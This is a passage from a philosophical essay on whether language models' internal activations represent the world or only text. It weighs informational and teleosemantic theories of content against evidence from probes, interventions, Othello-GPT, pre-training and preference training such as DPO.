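The model was wrong about two-thirds of the time, but the scoring was strict. For example, "wine" counted as an error if the expected answer was "dark red". Yetman concludes that the natural explanation, though not the only possible one, is that the model had learned the structure of the colour space.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar case using a network that learned modular addition, the kind we use for clock times, in which 8 + 7 = 3. At first it solved all its training examples but did poorly on new ones, as we would expect from memorisation. After thousands of further passes through the data, it could also solve new problems. Researchers found that it had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add by rotating. On a clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full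 turn plus 90°, the position of 3. The network later lost the components that had memorised the answers.

These results make pure memorisation implausible in the cases tested, but they don't rule out shortcuts. In an example from Yetman, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school, which she has never done from there. If she succeeds, we might infer that she has a map, at least in her head. But she could have tried every road, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. If she fails, she may still have had a map, perhaps an inaccurate one. Yetman concludes that no behaviour by itself proves that a system has representations, or that it lacks them.

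Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed such a shortcut for Othello-GPT. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the proposal, the network uses thousands of narrow rules, instead of a few general principles, to get from board positions to moves.

Whether this counts against representation depends on what the rules take as input. One rule might say that a certain move is legal if one neighbouring disc is "yours" and the disc beyond it is "mine". This rule covers a tiny fraction of the game, but it uses information about two squares, and a network with thousands of such rules would still be using its information about the board. A rule that a certain move is usually legal soon after someone plays A4 doesn't use the state of the board. Editing the state of a square would change the predictions of a network that relied on rules about squares, but not those of a network that relied only on rules about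 recent moves. Since the edits worked, Othello-GPT must rely at least partly on the board. The two kinds of rule can coexist, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a patchwork of heuristics may work alongside the network's model of the board.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious difficulty. They tested models on games, logic puzzles and navigation, using ideas from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory. Roughly, two sequences of steps lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are possible after both. For example, two routes that end at the same street corner should allow the same onward journeys. A model could predict a legal next turn after each route and still fail this test by accepting a longer journey after one route and rejecting it after the other.

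Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on existing tests even though their internal models varied in coherence, and those of city maps were not coherent. If a model treats two routes to the same corner differently, its later layers must be responding to something besides the location. Its activations may still carry a lot of information about the location, which a probe might extract almost perfectly.

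Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in cases like this, the representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. That may be right, but if we treat a model's successes as evidence of a map and explain away its failures by saying the map is complicated, its behaviour isn't evidence for or against a map. A better test would be to edit a city model's activations from one corner to another and see whether its onward journeys change to suit the new corner. If they do for some routes but not others, the model uses its information about location only in some circumstances, and we should attribute the representation only in those circumstances.

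### Whether the theory is still informational

Artiga and Sebastián allow that a theory could combine information with something else, such as a functional role, but they say such a theory would solve their problem only by going beyond information. One response is that use would explain why a state is a representation at all, and the probabilities would determine what it represents. This would still be an informational theory of content, though not a purely informational theory of representation.

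The roles of information and use are probably not so separate. The predator's state seemed to mean *bee* because of what it made the predator do, and the best way to tell a truth feature from a popularity feature was to see what later layers do with it. In both cases, use helps determine which content the state has, perhaps by selecting among candidates that information supplies.

A theory that adds use still needs information to explain how an activation helps a model respond to its current input. Suppose that a direction in Othello-GPT's activations had no correlation with the state of any square, but editing it still changed the predicted moves exactly as a change to one of the squares would. The direction would affect the network's behaviour, but it couldn't help the network respond to the game in progress.

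### Whether use favours the world over the text

Yetman argues that language models have representations, but deliberately leaves open whether these represent features of the world or only of text. Interventions don't settle this either, because they change the activation itself, not just one of the things it might represent. If we edit an activation from "no flood" to "flood" and the model starts to recommend evacuation, we would expect the same result whether the activation means that the river has flooded or that the text describes a flood.

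In some cases, the way a model uses an activation suggests that it represents text rather than things in the world. When a model writes a poem, some features become active before a line begins and help the model end that line with a particular word. The model uses the word for its sound, so it is natural to say that these features represent the word. It is also natural to assign a textual content to an activation that leads a model to choose "apples" over "apple".

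In other cases, a textual content seems to explain less. Suppose we could edit the activation for Lisbon so that a probe placed the city at Oslo's latitude. If the model then changed its answers about winter daylight, climate and the length of a flight to Cairo, all in the right direction, latitude would explain all the changes. A textual explanation would have to cite a pattern in the words that tend to appear near "Lisbon", and it isn't obvious why changing one such pattern would have all these effects. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it in this way.

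What the model does with its output may matter even more. In the earlier example, an activation matches a newspaper's flood report more often than it matches the flood itself. If the model's task is to predict the rest of the article, it does well when the activation matches the report, even if the report is wrong, because an article that falsely reports a flood will continue to describe one. But if the model controls a sluice gate, it does well when the activation matches the river, and a false report will lead it to open the gate unnecessarily. The activation and the computation that produces it may be identical in both cases. Use can therefore favour the flood over the report as the activation's content only if something makes controlling the gate, and not predicting the article, the relevant task.

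## Whether training gives activations the function of tracking the world

The network's training history could make controlling the sluice gate the relevant task. Suppose engineers trained the network to control the gate, and training preserved the activation because it helped the network open the gate in floods. Then the activation arguably has the function of tracking floods, even if it matches newspaper reports more closely than it matches floods. Philosophers call theories that explain content in terms of function teleosemantic.

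On the most widely held view, a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it is still there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is their function. A stopped heart still has this function but is failing to perform it. Likewise, a state whose function is to carry information about bees misrepresents a dronefly, no matter how often droneflies set it off. Predators have the state because of bees, since avoiding an insect benefited them only if it was a bee.

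### How function could fix content

Dretske adopted a theory of this kind in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) illustrates it with a bird that eats flies. Suppose a young bird has a neural state that tends to occur when a fly is nearby. If the bird pecks on these occasions, it gets food, and reinforcement learning gradually connects the state to pecking. Learning recruits the state because it indicates flies, and this gives the state the function of indicating flies. When the bird later pecks, the state is what Dretske calls the triggering cause, which explains why the bird pecks now. The structuring cause is the earlier correlation between the state and flies, which explains why the state leads to pecking at all. What the state indicated therefore helps explain what the bird does.

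Buckner argues that the theory can't combine definite contents with a realistic account of error. If a state indicates flies only when a fly is certain to be present, as in Dretske's earlier theory, the bird can't make errors until it leaves the environment in which it learned. But animals make mistakes while they learn, and people keep improving their skills for decades. If a weaker correlation is enough, too many contents qualify. Suppose that during learning the state occurs 100 times, always when there is a small dark speck, and that 90 of these specks are edible and 80 are flies. The state indicates specks best, and edibility best explains why pecking was rewarded, yet we would probably have chosen *fly* as the content.

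Karen Neander proposed a different way to choose among such candidates, limited to perceptual states. According to Martinez's review of her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, a state means that a C is present if the perceptual system has the function of producing that state in response to Cs, because they are Cs. For example, certain neurons in a toad's brain respond to small, dark, moving things. Toads benefit from these neurons because such things are usually food, but the visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value, so on Neander's theory the content is *small, dark, moving thing*. The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state. Hunting benefits the toad only if it catches food, so on Millikan's approach the content is something like *food*.

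Neander also addresses the distality problem, arguing that a state represents a cow and not the light from the cow because the visual system has the function of responding to cows by responding to light, but not of responding to light by responding to cows. This rule would also favour floods over reports of floods as what a network's activations represent, since a network can respond to floods only by responding to text about them. But the rule applies only to things that the system already has the function of responding to, and we are still trying to find out whether floods are among them.

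Shea begins with the tasks that the whole system performs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains how Shea identifies them. An outcome counts as success if, in the past, outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that now produces it. The three processes that can stabilise dispositions in this way are natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an individual's own survival. A frog's disposition to snap at little black flying things has lasted because those things have usually been flies, or at least nutritious, so the frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches an inedible black pellet. The frog's internal states represent the conditions they must track for us to explain how it succeeds.

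Shea's theory doesn't require evolution, because feedback can stabilise a disposition within one lifetime. Landau and Keren point out that this makes the theory easier to apply to language models. We then have to ask what feedback the models have received.

### The objection from next-token prediction

In pre-training, the only feedback is how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues popularized the label "stochastic parrots" for the charge that language models merely reproduce statistical patterns in their training text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that we can read this charge as a claim about function: nothing in the training selected states for tracking the world, so no state has that function. The philosopher Patrick Butlin reached a similar conclusion in 2021, though according to Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic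 intentionality* (2024), he has since modified this view.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" has made a mistake if its task is to give the true answer, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Pre-training rewards only prediction, so it wouldn't discourage a false answer that people usually give.

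The arithmetic of training makes the objection more precise. Take a feature that feeds directly into the network's score for one word. After each passage, gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, changes the strength of this connection by

change = η × a × (y − p)

where η is a small constant, a is how strongly the feature fired, y is 1 if the word came next and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability the network gave it. Suppose a flood feature fires with strength 1 on 100 passages. The next word is "evacuated" in 30 of them, and the network gave that word a probability of 0.1 each time. The changes add up to η × (30 − 10), or 20η, so the connection grows stronger. Now suppose that ten of the passages falsely report a flood, and three of these continue with "evacuated". They contribute 2η, exactly as ten true reports with the same next words would. Whether the river flooded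 makes no difference except through the text.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough for a theory of function to apply to it. Evolution keeps traits that improve fitness, and training keeps weights that reduce prediction error. They note that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in a direction that reduces error. They don't think this difference matters, because both are optimisation processes that let us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal.

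*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference talk, questions whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind that can give states representational functions. Dretske's theory requires that a state's past correlations explain why it now has the effects it has. Gradient descent meets this condition, because the flood feature's connection to "evacuated" grew stronger when the two occurred together more often than the network predicted. The theory doesn't require selection among competitors, which Dretske's bird didn't have either, so it can apply to gradient descent even though training alters a single network.

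This history also excludes some of the information that a probe might find from what an activation has the function of carrying. An activation at the word "colour" may carry information about the voltage of the writer's wall sockets, because the spelling is a clue to the writer's country. But if that information never helped with prediction, it doesn't explain why the activation has the properties it has. In that case it is a by-product, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood.

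If functions depend on history, two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. (The name comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp.) The two networks would answer every prompt the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the untrained network's states would refer to nothing, because no process selected them. They add that even brief further training could begin to supply the missing functions.

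This is awkward if content is supposed to help explain what a model does, because the Swamp LLM's states would do everything the trained model's states do. A defender can reply, as Dretske might, that the trained network works this way because of its training history, while the Swamp LLM works only by chance. That difference is real, but it doesn't help explain how either network computes its next answer.

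Another worry is that selection may be too common. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 symposium post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that regulate temperature, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If those states represent the temperature, representation is much less of an achievement than it sounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, because they think that many simple organisms have states with content and that neurons can represent edges without understanding anything about edges.

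### Replies to the parrot charge

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's four replies is that the charge would also apply to people, whose thinking involves much pattern recognition and statistical learning. This answers the view that learning from patterns can never produce representation. It doesn't answer the argument about function, because a person who mistakes a shadow for a step may fall and be corrected, while training doesn't correct a network in this way when a text is false.

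They also point to abilities that nobody explicitly trained the models to have, such as learning a new task from a few examples. This is an odd defence if function depends on selection, because the states behind an ability that training didn't select may have no function related to it. Their appeal to interpretability findings has a similar limitation. Probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and that later layers use it, but not why training produced the state.

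A much better reply is that a network might represent the world because doing so helps it predict text. A grasp of physics, for example, would help it predict the next word in a physics textbook. Natural selection favours reproduction, but a frog's visual states are not all about reproduction. Some of them help it catch flies, which in turn helps it reproduce. In the same way, training a network only to predict text doesn't imply that all its states are about tokens.

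Flies explain the frog's success because a pellet that merely looks like a fly provides no food. But a false report of a flood is as useful as a true one for predicting the rest of an article. To establish that the network has states with the function of tracking floods, the reply still has to show that tracking the river, and not just the report, helped the network in some training cases.

### What pre-training might select for

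Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this reply into an argument. They distinguish a network's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate functions that it performs by doing so. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Because each situation has so many possible descriptions, tracking situations is a more efficient way to predict text than memorising it.
2. Training therefore favours states that track the situations.
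3. A state that training favours because it tracks something has the function of tracking it.
4. So pre-training can give states the function of tracking the world.

They support the claim about efficiency by citing a proof by Delétang and colleagues that minimising prediction loss is equivalent to compressing the text as much as possible. They argue that if a few hidden causes generated the data, the best compression will separate those causes. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose board features emerged because they helped it predict legal moves. They claim this only for limited domains such as games.

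The weak point is the step from predicting text efficiently to tracking the world, since a network could track the content shared by all wordings of a report without tracking whether it is true. But for some texts, tracking whether a report is true improves prediction. Imagine 1,000 articles that each begin with a witness's claim about whether the river flooded and end with the reading from an accurate gauge. Half of the witnesses were at the river and were right 95% of the time. The others had only heard rumours and were right 65% of the time. A network that tracks only the witness's claim, which is right in 80% of the articles, is left with about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the reading. One that also considers where the witness was reduces this to an average of 0.61 bits by estimating whether the river really flooded.

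The feedback still consists entirely of text. But the state helps because the witness and the gauge depended on the same river, so the river is part of why training kept the state. This suggests that pre-training can select for tracking the world when different parts of a text depend independently on the same fact, which isn't limited to games. One could still argue that the state's function is to track the upcoming gauge sentence. Millikan's approach might even favour this view, because the later layers benefit from the predicted words actually appearing.

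Grindrod objects that a network could learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language well even if no expression in it referred to anything, so there would be no world for the network's states to track. This shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee reference, but the states of a network trained on ordinary language might still refer. The objection is stronger against Othello-GPT, because training would have produced the same network if someone had invented its 60 tokens as a meaningless puzzle with the same rules.

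Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a prompt can itself set a task for a model. If the prompt lists several colour names with their RGB codes, the correct code for the next name depends on the colour. They cite work suggesting that transformers can perform something like gradient descent within a single computation, and they propose that this selects activations suited to the task. This history of selection is very short, however, and the model receives no feedback on its answer. If the examples in the prompt are wrong, we should expect the model to follow them anyway.

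### Training on human ratings

Coelho Mollo and Millière's other argument, which they consider more straightforward, concerns training after pre-training. Developers usually train a chatbot further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simplified case in which judges always prefer the more accurate answer. Training then makes accurate answers more likely and inaccurate ones less likely. It therefore favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers by carrying information about the world, and so these states acquire the function of carrying that information. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can have this function without always performing it.

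They illustrate this with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Let r be the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. For each pair, DPO reduces

loss = log₂(1 + r^(−β))

where β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. Suppose we ask for the capital of Australia, and the model initially gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. A judge prefers "Canberra". If training reverses the two probabilities, the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" rise from 1/2 to 2, so r is 4. With β at 1, the loss falls from 1 to 0.32.

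Truth affects the result of this formula only through the judge. If the judge believed that Sydney was the capital, the same calculation would reward "Sydney". The 2026 conference talk raises this problem more generally, as the need to show that training selects for states of the world and not merely for people's representations of them.

How serious this is depends on why the judges make mistakes. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose the false one in 100 cases, 60 because of common misconceptions and 40 because of careless slips. A model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 900 times. One that learns the misconceptions can win it 960 times, but it can't learn the slips because they follow no pattern. Training therefore favours truth when judges are well informed or make only random errors, but it favours a misconception when they share it. A frog is in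 a better position because whether its catch feeds it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

One reply is that the ratings have a purpose. Developers ask judges for accuracy and might replace one who kept rewarding false answers. Williams likewise argues that this kind of training selects against false or inappropriate answers because they are false or inappropriate, even though it depends on human judgement. The model's functions would then depend partly on what people want and believe. That would be circular in a theory that aims to explain all content in naturalistic terms, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need to explain all content at once. They say that some representations acquire their content with the help of other representations, as when someone learns about uranium from a teacher, and that a language model's states are of this kind.

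The argument is strongest when feedback depends on the facts rather than on a judge's opinion, as when a developer rewards a model for writing a program that runs correctly. In their symposium post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robotic systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines language and images with records of actions. They think at least some of the internal states persist through training because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the intended way. But a system that learns only to copy a person's recorded movements gets no direct feedback on whether the movements worked.

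The ratings also may not explain why a feature persists. Pre-training has already produced features for cities, dates and people. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the states that help the model give true answers persist through further training because of the information they carry. But DPO also discourages large changes to the model, so a feature might persist because nothing changed it. To show that the ratings gave it a function, one would have to show that training would have altered or weakened the feature if it had stopped helping the model answer accurately.

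Grindrod also objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and that models were already impressive before it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since simple animals can have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. This is a fair reply to the objection as stated. But if pre-training supplies no functions that concern the world, then a short period of rating answers about geography gives content to features that already guided almost the same answers. This is possible, but the content would then contribute very little to explaining the answers.

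### Structural correspondence

Williams considers a theory on which states represent things through the pattern of relations among the states. On a map, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between towns. Certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells mirror those among the places. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this correspondence to find the shortest path.

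Correspondences are even easier to find than correlations. Distances in a frog's neural activation space might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that later processing respond to the relations among activations, and that the match between these relations and the outside structure help explain the system's success. The second requirement again depends on training history, because that history determines which outcomes are successes.

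It also raises again the question of whether activations track text or the world. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the relations among language models' activations for colour words partly match those among the colours themselves. But people's use of colour words might have the same structure. If so, the models could be relying on the match with usage, and the match with the colours would be a side effect.

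Capitals offer a way to test whether activations track the world or only the statistics of text. Merullo and colleagues found that adding a particular vector to some models' activations turns countries into capitals. A vector extracted from a prompt about Poland and Warsaw also moved the model from China towards Beijing and from Somalia towards Mogadishu, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the models use a relation among activations. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the statistics of which names occur together. The two should differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, where the best-known city is not the capital. If matching the real relation improves performance more, that is evidence that the network relies on it. Performance here means the quality of predictions for a model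 trained only to predict text, and the truth of answers for one trained on accuracy ratings.

A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to part of this test. They shifted two models' activations for cities away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. The models then did worse at naming the country each city was in, so they evidently use something related to location. But as Williams notes, the study didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing word statistics. It also measured whether the models' answers were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

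Mallory thinks that a network's vehicles also represent in different ways. Some are like arbitrary names, as in certain methods of assigning vectors to tokens. Others vary with what they represent, and the relations among these can also represent something if the network uses them. In the 2026 special issue on representation, Corey Maley argues against distinguishing the last two cases. Mallory keeps the distinction but accepts Maley's point that several vehicles can correspond to the same thing. This pluralism fits the evidence about training quite well. The same activation may contain a state that represents a word and another that represents a latitude, and the two may have different functions.

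### Linguistic meaning, future learning and explanatory glosses

Grindrod concludes that we should look to theories of linguistic meaning rather than theories of mental content. The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can interact with the person or thing named and add new information to what the community associates with the name. Consumers rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of all the names they use.

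Millikan's theory of language leads to a similar result. People keep using words and sentence forms because they serve speakers and hearers, for example by giving hearers true beliefs. A new use of a word inherits this function if the function helps explain why a person or machine produced the word again. Grindrod thinks language models' words meet this condition, because training makes the models sensitive to the factors that led people to use those words. This is a plausible account of how a chatbot's sentences could be meaningful. But even if the printed word "Paris" refers to Paris because it belongs to a human practice, it doesn't follow that any activation in the model refers to Paris.

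Buckner bases a state's content on the system's future learning instead of its past. The content is whatever the state tends to gain better information about as the system itself learns from its prediction errors. My concept of an apple is about apples, even if I sometimes apply it to wax fruit, because I can discover the mistake and learn to tell the difference. The theory allows for errors during learning, which was the difficulty for Dretske's strict version. However, Buckner intends it for whole agents, and it is awkward to apply to a language model whose weights no longer change. Such a model may correct a mistake within a conversation, but the correction doesn't improve how it represents apples in later conversations. If pre-training continued, prediction errors would improve the states' information about the river only where the text itself exposed false reports.

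Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, doubts that any of these theories can determine a single content. Even for the frog, supporters of teleosemantics have at different times proposed *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. Egan thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain. *Fly* is a good choice for explaining how the frog gets by in its environment, while *small dark moving thing* may be better for explaining how its visual system works. On this view, the vehicles, the computations and their correlations with the environment are real, but the content is a gloss that helps people see how the computation accounts for the ability they wanted to explain.

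Egan's view limits the content we can assign. We could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they tracked share prices. In the flood example, the view suggests that we should describe the activation in terms of the river when explaining how the network controls the gate, and in terms of the report when explaining how it continues an article. Engineers might well talk this way in practice. But this makes content depend on an explainer, which informational theories are meant to avoid. On Egan's view, the hypothesis that activations refer to the world could be a useful way to describe a network, but it wouldn't be true of the network independently of our interests.

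### What information still contributes

If function determines content, we can ask again, as Artiga and Sebastián do, what is left for information to do. When Neander says that a state carries information about something, she means only that the thing caused the state. In a review, Martinez suggests that it would be clearer to call this a causal theory, because information in Shannon's sense doesn't favour the bug that the toad sees over the light on its retina. By the data processing inequality, the toad's neurons carry at least as much information about the light as about the bug.

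A system can also have the function of responding to something without its response having the function of carrying information about that thing. Neander gives the example of melatonin, a hormone that causes sleepiness, which many animals produce in response to fading light. Martinez replies that the body may have the function of producing melatonin at night, but the melatonin itself has only the function of making the animal sleepy.

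Information still seems necessary to explain why training keeps a feature, because a feature that carried no information about floods couldn't have helped a network deal with them. Once the feature has acquired its function, its correlation with floods can weaken without changing its content, just as a broken fuel gauge is still supposed to show how much fuel is in the tank. So information helps give the feature its function, and the function determines what counts as an error.

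Replacing information with causation would also exclude some contents that a language model might have. A state that a model forms from today's polls can carry information about tomorrow's election result, although the result didn't cause it. If training kept such states because they predicted results correctly, they could represent the results under a theory based on information, but not under one that requires the represented thing to cause the state.

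Function can also help informational theories by settling which probabilities determine a feature's content. If these are the probabilities that held while training was shaping the feature, its content doesn't depend on the mix of prompts each customer sends, whereas on Usher's account it could. But training has several stages, and a feature that helped to predict text in one stage and to produce accurate answers in another may have acquired a different function in each.
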